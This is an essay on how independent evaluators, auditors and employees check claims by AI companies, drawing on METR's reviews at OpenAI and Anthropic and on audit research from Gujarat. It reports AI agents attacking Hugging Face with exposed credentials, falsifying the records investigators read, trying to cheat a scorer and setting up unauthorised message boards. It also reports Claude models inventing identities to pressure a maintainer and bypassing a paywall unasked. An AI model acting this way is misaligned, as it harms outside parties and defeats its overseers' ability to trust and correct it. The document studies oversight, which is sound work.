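Some agents had tried to falsify the records METR was reading. METR found only small and obvious alterations, but could not rule out subtler ones. It had far too much text for three people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and judging the agents too charitably, and said it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

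The investigators had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. METR's transcripts supported the end date. OpenAI said it chose the start date because agents had first gained administrator access to the server that day, but METR did not check this.

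The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how extensive the security damage was, or how well OpenAI had responded. According to METR's proposals, as reported by The Decoder, investigators trying to explain the behaviour would need to search the training data for similar incidents and ideally run experiments with parts of the data removed.

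METR confirmed the account of what the agents did and added to it. It did not examine what OpenAI's managers did, and it had no chance to check OpenAI's report before publication. Someone deciding how far to believe OpenAI's leaders would most want to know who heard about the message board in May and whom they told, but OpenAI has said only that an internal team noticed the activity.

### Why the warnings came out late

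OpenAI said that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. It acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

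Both accounts can be true if the researchers knew about the boards but the security leaders did not. OpenAI has not explained why the news did not reach the security leaders. The researchers may have thought it was just a curiosity, or they may have told a manager who did nothing.

OpenAI also disclosed in August that on 26 May, in unrelated work, agents had used other people's exposed login details to create pages on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI said it had no evidence connecting this with the July attack. The disclosure came three months after the incident, and Hugging Face might have wanted to know in June, before the attack.

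Some incidents happen where an outsider is already watching. OpenAI said incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Summaries published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describe two cases involving Anthropic's Claude models. In a test run by the institute, one model invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of harm. In the other case, Axios reported that Claude had got round a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia during an internal Anthropic project, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic confirmed this and said the model had not reached any individual voter's records.

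A later check at OpenAI covered the safeguards that the first investigation had excluded. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it was up to 21 July, and found weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

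At Anthropic, METR was checking an estimate, which is harder to settle than whether a break-in took place. Anthropic had estimated in its August risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety framework uses it in the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to something like faster growth in computing power.

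METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the question for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but according to Brinsa, METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive the unreleased models for its own testing.

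METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

The published evidence for "twice" is less firm than the headline suggests. METR's main measure, which combines scores from many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

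Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result. An executive could therefore have quoted the figure truthfully and still given listeners a badly exaggerated idea of how fast the models were improving.

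#### What the August report understated

METR also compared Anthropic's August report with a private version and judged that the public one had understated the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement and mattered only because the threshold was two.

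Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. In early November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought, based on the published evidence, that Anthropic had already met it.

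On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that its August wording was wrong. It is also unclear whether METR's findings changed the company's mind, because Anthropic had already called the threshold imminent and had seen the findings before publication, when it had the right to redact them.

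### What redaction does to a finding

Anthropic used that right to remove most of METR's most informative evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed the kinds of material it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow research.

The redaction of information about the bottlenecks is a serious loss, because they bear on whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He suggested that Congress demand the full version. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

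That argument is plausible for a training method but weaker for a simple total. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power, which METR's assessment does not confirm, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such measures.

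A good redaction agreement at least lets readers see where material was removed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Its agreement with OpenAI guaranteed only that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. In practice, METR and OpenAI agreed on how to describe the cuts, and OpenAI removed much less. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report and let METR paraphrase others.

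### When METR agreed with the company

METR has often agreed with Anthropic about the size of a risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

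In May, METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it. This was the most useful thing METR said, more so than whether it agreed or disagreed, because six months later it judged that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

A review from March is a better example of confirmed candour. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Only an outsider who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions is well placed to say this.

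Anthropic also allowed a third review to be published intact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and if the company had used its veto, the public might never have heard of the review.

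| | Hugging Face attack | Speed of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's February report on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | OpenAI and METR agreed seven questions; OpenAI set the dates | METR controlled its methods and conclusions; Anthropic dropped one planned check | Anthropic chose the claim, and METR judged the argument for it |
| What the outsiders saw | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, but not the unreleased models | The report, other private material and answers to questions |
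| What the company withheld | From METR: direct access to its systems. From the public: some quotations and details of training | From METR: some requests were open to refusal. From the public: most of the key evidence | From the public: the additional material that METR saw |
| What the outsiders concluded | Far more agents took part than people had thought, and they mainly wanted to cheat the scorer | Progress was about twice as fast, and the August report had understated it | The risk was very low, but Anthropic had not shown this |
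| What changed afterwards | OpenAI supplied more data during the work, and announced better monitoring and incident response | Anthropic said that it had met its threshold | METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report |

### Whether anyone lied

Showing that a company deceived people requires evidence that someone there knew the truth and meant others to believe something else. METR reported no such evidence in any of these cases. But it had agreed not to examine OpenAI's own response, so the lack of reported evidence means little in OpenAI's case.

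Most of what went wrong at OpenAI seems to have been error followed by delay. Responders misjudged an alarm in June and repaired a server in July without understanding what the agents were doing. Once OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it told the victim the same day and the public the next, which suggests it did not plan to hide the attack. The period before that is less clear. The New York Times, rather than the investigators OpenAI had invited, made public the internal emails about ignored cybersecurity concerns.

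Anthropic's August wording is closer to a failure of candour. The company privately thought the true figure might exceed two, but left this out of a document written to inform the public about risk. It also gave METR both versions to compare, which it probably would not have done if it had meant to deceive anyone. More likely, the company was optimistic or habitually chose the more comfortable of two accurate sentences.

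The miscounted survey answer was probably just a mistake. Like the August wording, it favoured Anthropic, but two examples are too few to show a pattern, and reviewers look harder for errors that favour a company. The drafts of the August report would be better evidence. If an early draft included the possibility of exceeding two, the comments beside it might show who removed it and why.

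## What makes a checker independent

OpenAI did not pay METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it set the dates that the investigation covered and limited how many of the agents' own words METR could publish. METR was freer in some respects than in others, and so is almost every checker. Independence comes down to five questions:

1. Who appoints the checker, and who can replace it?
2. Who pays?
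3. Who decides what the checker examines?
4. Who controls which records, systems and staff the checker sees?
5. Who decides what the public learns?

An academic who tests a chatbot that is on sale can choose what to study and publish the results without anyone's permission, but sees only what any customer sees. The government funds the UK's AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year according to Brundage and colleagues, but the institute needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model. A listed American company pays its own auditor, but law and professional standards largely determine what the audit covers, the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts if managers withhold records, and the company has to publish the auditor's opinion.

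Doing well on four of these questions may not make up for failing the fifth. For example, a checker who is funded by a charity and free to publish anything has little to report without access. Even with access to every file, a checker may avoid opening the most damaging ones if the company can hire a more lenient auditor next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how appointment and pay affect a checker's independence comes from factory audits in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the state pollution board.

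The system had many formal safeguards, but the factories chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The rules fixed the contents of the report and required it to be sent to the regulator, so factories had little control over scope or disclosure. The board certified each audit team, reviewed the certificate every two years and could withdraw it for a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

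Four economists worked with the board to test an alternative. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

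- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

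Towards the end, the colleges repeated some readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of soot and dust readings as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where a factory would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

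Some audit firms worked at the same time for factories that had hired them and for factories assigned to them, and they reported more violations at the assigned ones. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Some factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

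The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom took severe action against a factory slightly over the limit but usually did when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

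Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The evidence that rechecks had a separate effect is weaker. More money alone was probably not enough, since firms that earned it from assigned factories still reported less honestly elsewhere. The data also don't isolate the effect of random assignment.

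Gujarat began assigning auditors at random statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

A lenient auditor would be harder to expose at an AI company than at a textile factory. An inspector can measure a factory's waste water again a week later with standard equipment, but two competent experts may disagree about whether a safety review was thorough. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers suggest that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors. Even so, the experiment shows that certificates, fixed reporting rules and the threat of disqualification can all fail when a firm chooses and pays its own auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work.

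### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest because the borrower usually chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of mortgages and other loans. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Duflo and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund finding that 80% of those rated AAA by Standard & Poor's in 2005–2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009.

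Honest agencies' ratings would also have looked bad after house prices collapsed, but other research gives more direct evidence that money influenced ratings. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's monitoring team had judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake.

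Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act, which exposed rating agencies to more lawsuits and penalties and made them disclose more. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to new investments of this kind, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, so borrowers could still choose their agency.

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found no evidence that corporate bond ratings had become more accurate after the law. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades than before. The study did not cover the mortgage investments that had done the most damage, so the law may have worked better there. Still, the findings are a reason not to rely on legal liability alone, because an AI auditor who mainly fears being sued can fill a report with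 so many cautions that readers can't tell which ones matter.

### Money, jobs and contracts among AI evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI get most of their money from charities and AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charitable money lets an evaluator do without company fees, but donors may have interests too. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a prominent donor to AI safety research and led an early investment round in Anthropic.

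An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on the company for future access. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may tempt evaluators to soften their conclusions. METR's record is some evidence against that. In 2026 it called Anthropic's evidence on one risk inadequate, and it later said that the company had understated another risk. This evidence is limited because the public cannot see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

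People also move between AI companies and the organisations that check them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as a project at a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes how former OpenAI staff founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to set standards for AI audits. Former insiders know which questions would embarrass a laboratory and where to find the answers, but they may also have friends there, own its shares or hope to return.

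An American accounting firm cannot audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want similar cooling-off periods for people who move from an AI company to its auditor or from the auditor to the company. Because experts are scarce, they would let the company's recent employees work on narrow technical questions under somebody else's direction. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

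They also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client. Other industries often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That threshold would be difficult to apply here, because if one specialist firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and did no other work, each would provide about 17%. The threshold would have to be higher, or the firm would need clients outside frontier AI.

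Most evaluators work under private contracts negotiated separately with each company, and sometimes the public does not learn the evaluator's name. In December 2025 several of them, including METR and Transluce, formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published a standard called AEF-1. Under this standard, payment must not depend on the result, evaluators must disclose conflicts such as financial dependence, and they should be free to choose their methods. The rules are sensible, but evaluators wrote them for themselves and no law requires anyone to follow them.

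### The auditors promised under the accord

The White House accord leaves most of the five questions to the companies. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reported the day after the signing that the accord named no auditors. The accord also has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest.

| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | METR at OpenAI, 2026 | Auditors under the accord |
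|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The factory | Researchers, at random | OpenAI invited METR | The company |
| Pay | The factory | A central pool | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | Not specified, so probably the company |
| Scope | The regulator | The regulator | Agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Access | The factory knew when the auditor was coming | The same, but with unannounced rechecks | OpenAI supplied data on request | Not specified |
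| Publication | The regulator received the report | The regulator received the report | METR published, with OpenAI limiting quotations | Not specified |

An accord auditor could therefore have less independence than the old auditors in Gujarat, who at least had to report to a regulator. A company could also give its auditor much more independence, for instance by letting its independent directors hire the auditor and promising to publish the conclusions.

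One critic of the accord, Avani Desai, runs Schellman, a firm that offers accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules requiring it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both honour the accord with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of auditors' work.

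Patrick Sullivan, who works for A-LIGN, another audit firm, calls for rules for "people like me" in his article *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). Its summary says that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". That is an openly stated commercial motive, but undercutting is a real problem. In Gujarat, many of the most reputable auditors told Duflo and colleagues that they had cut back or closed their audit business and moved into consulting because cheap reports had driven down prices.

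The critics have an interest in the remedy they propose, which is more a reason to examine that remedy than to dismiss their complaint. Established audit firms would naturally favour requiring a qualification they already hold. A rule that admitted only accredited accountants could exclude METR, whose staff know far more than accountants about how AI agents misbehave. METR, in turn, might undervalue people who know how to trace a missing approval if it wrote the rule. Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies a person to judge everything.

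### Can the remedies work with so few experts?

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) argues that an Illinois law requires audits from a profession that does not yet exist. Picking auditors at random from such a small group might give a company one who does not understand its systems.

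Companies also object to admitting people they do not trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading AI companies, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". Companies have good reason to worry about who can see their model weights. But they already admit financial auditors and hire outsiders to attack their computer systems, so the need for secrecy does not justify excluding every outsider, although companies choose the ones they admit now.

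Random assignment could allow for both concerns. An outside body could keep a list of qualified teams and draw one for each company. The company could reject a team only by giving the body a specific reason, such as a security risk or a tie to a competitor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and three or four years might suit an AI laboratory. Even with only five teams on the list, a company could not reward a lenient one with another contract.

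Pooling the fees would be easier. A moderately thorough audit costs roughly $1 million, so six companies would need to contribute about $6 million a year in total, a trivial sum for companies of their size. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. That would stop one company from punishing its own auditor, but the industry as a whole could still withhold money if the reports were unwelcome. A compulsory levy, set for several years and run by someone outside the industry, would be safer.

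Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay auditors, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work for ordinary losses, but an insurer has much less reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost far more than the policy could pay. The researchers recommend no particular model because so little evidence exists beyond Gujarat, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to companies paying their own auditors. The six signatories have instead promised to hire their own auditors by 31 December.

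Accreditation would keep out plainly unqualified auditors, but every auditor in Gujarat's old system was certified. Accreditation works better when somebody also inspects the auditors' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

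Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors helps even when their clients go on paying them. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that admitted American inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

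Rechecks also need relatively few people. If inspectors repeat one reading in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance that none of them will be rechecked. A second team could likewise re-examine a few of the AI releases that the first audit team approved. It would need the evidence that the first team saw, which is a good reason to preserve records made at the time. Germer (2026) makes the same point about the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

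An auditor should have a right to publish, though it need not cover everything the auditor sees. In an article summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute says evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold material such as data on biological weapons. An auditor should also be free to disclose who paid for the audit, what the company refused to show, and whether the company changed the scope after work began.

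The auditor should also be able to say why the work ended. When a listed American company changes its financial auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over the accounts. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's explanation. Under a similar rule, an AI company could still replace a strict auditor, but it would have to disclose the change and any recent disagreement with the auditor.

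Insisting on all of this at once could lose evaluators the access they have now. OpenAI let METR return and gave it far more transcripts under an arrangement that fell short on several of the five questions, and it might have refused a stricter one. Evidence gathered on those terms is still useful if the evaluator discloses them, as METR did. But a company that invites a checker voluntarily can also stop inviting it, so the firmer remedies probably depend on a law or on customers and insurers who refuse to do business without an audit.

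## Employees as a source of evidence

A company needs its own staff even if it stops inviting evaluators. The people who ran a safety test know whether it took place, how long they had and what worried them, and they can compare this with what their chief executive says in public. Murati could check what she says Altman told her about a safety review by asking the company's lawyer, whereas a customer who heard the same claim would have had nobody to ask.

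OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. A year later, the Sun Journal carried a report that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure for the model GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already set. The company had invited staff to a party for the product before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An outsider could not have learned about the pressure by testing the finished model. The three people who described it stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

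### Why most staff say nothing

AI companies make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and anyone who breaks one risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Employees often hold much of their wealth in company shares, so a damaging disclosure can cost them money even if nobody finds out who made it. Few companies build frontier models, so an employee known for leaking may struggle to find work at another one.

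Many employees also know only part of the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, complained that its joint safety board with Microsoft rarely seemed to slow anything down, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. His example was Microsoft's test in India. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint, that it concerned what "some employees believed", and that Microsoft denied it. The New Yorker reported much the same breach two years later, so he seems to have been right, but readers in 2024 had little reason to believe him over Microsoft.

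Silence from staff is weak evidence that a company's assurance is true when few employees know the facts, or when the company has frightened those who do. Suppose that each employee who knows an assurance is false has a 5% chance of speaking up, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one will speak is 64% if 20 people know, but only 14% if three know. If a threat cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 will speak falls to 18%.

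### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million.

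In his apology, Altman said he had not known "this was happening". He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but promised that OpenAI would not take back what people had earned. He said the company had been correcting the papers for about a month.

Vox then published some of the documents. Altman's signature, dated April 2023, was on the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Several provisions in those papers let OpenAI take equity back or stop former staff from selling it. Other executives had signed exit letters that stated the threat explicitly. According to Vox, some departing employees had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

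Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read or remembered the provisions, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. He may also have meant that he did not know managers were using the provisions to pressure departing employees. Messages between him and the lawyers from early 2023 might settle this, but none has become public. His statement may well have been honest, but it was not fully candid. People judging his claim of ignorance needed to know that he had signed papers giving the company this power, and they learned it from a journalist.

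Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, keeping it only in agreements where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to talk to them. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked OpenAI about its own rules against retaliation, noting that it already required its suppliers to have strict rules against it and channels for whistleblowers.

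### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Two of the OpenAI employees whose emails The New York Times described in September 2026 had first taken their concerns to top executives, months before the attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge the models' abilities or to keep them secure, according to the newspaper's story, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives wanted faster tests so the models could come out on time, and the two employees said no extra security measures followed.

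The news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a fuller version of the story in Chinese, titled *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视*. Staff said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. If so, any assurance Altman gave about security depended on what others told him. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, replied that OpenAI took every report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some development to strengthen security.

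Researchers at the security firm Hacktron described a similar reception when they told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. They said the company at first questioned their methods, and Stuckey disparaged their efforts in a shared message channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Their account somewhat supports the employees', because they did not work at OpenAI and so had no workplace grievance against it.

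The emails are good evidence that executives had heard the concern, since the newspaper saw the messages. They don't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Staff at a large company raise many worries, and after an accident somebody can usually find one that seems to have predicted it. To judge whether the executives were reckless, an investigator would need to know what other warnings they received that spring and what they did about each.

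*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that such complaints went back years. Five people said that staff raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch and took them to top executives and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working. One source said that in August the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

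### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House accord, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups in which they disputed the accusation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

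NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes each of three employees on the reasons they were given for their firing. All three worked on making OpenAI's models safe or keeping them aligned with human intentions.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Helped investigate the Hugging Face attack; worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning monitorable | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, and the stated reason was a pretext |
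| Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Wang | Coined "pacing" as a term for slowing frontier development so that safety can catch up | She had accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work, and could not get the IT department to remove it |

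Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and are firmly on the researchers' side, write that Wang says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

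OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. It also said the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader whom OpenAI did not name wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The leader also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor AI models, and let safety researchers inside and outside the company talk openly.

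The investigation and the messages are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Balesni acknowledges sharing material outside the company, and Wang acknowledges opening someone else's email, either of which could have broken a rule. OpenAI might also have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. But the researchers say it would not give those details even to them, which is harder to justify. Even if they did break rules, OpenAI may have punished them more severely because of their views. The best evidence would be how it treated other employees who broke the same rules.

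METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals and may owe OpenAI confidentiality.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors on 16 November. The researchers also feared that former colleagues would become afraid to speak, which may have happened whatever the real reason for the dismissals. An employee who now has to answer an evaluator's question knows that Korbak lost his job after doing similar work, but not what he is supposed to have done wrong.

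### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers, or from using contracts to stop them from reporting. To be protected, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

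These protections are strong but narrow. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher, but not a contractor or a sales engineer who noticed that a test had not taken place. A risk is "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so a warning about poorly monitored hacking tests might not have qualified, although OpenAI's agents went on to attack a real company.

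The law also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, this part of the law probably would not help him, but it might if he could show that an earlier warning to his managers contributed to his dismissal.

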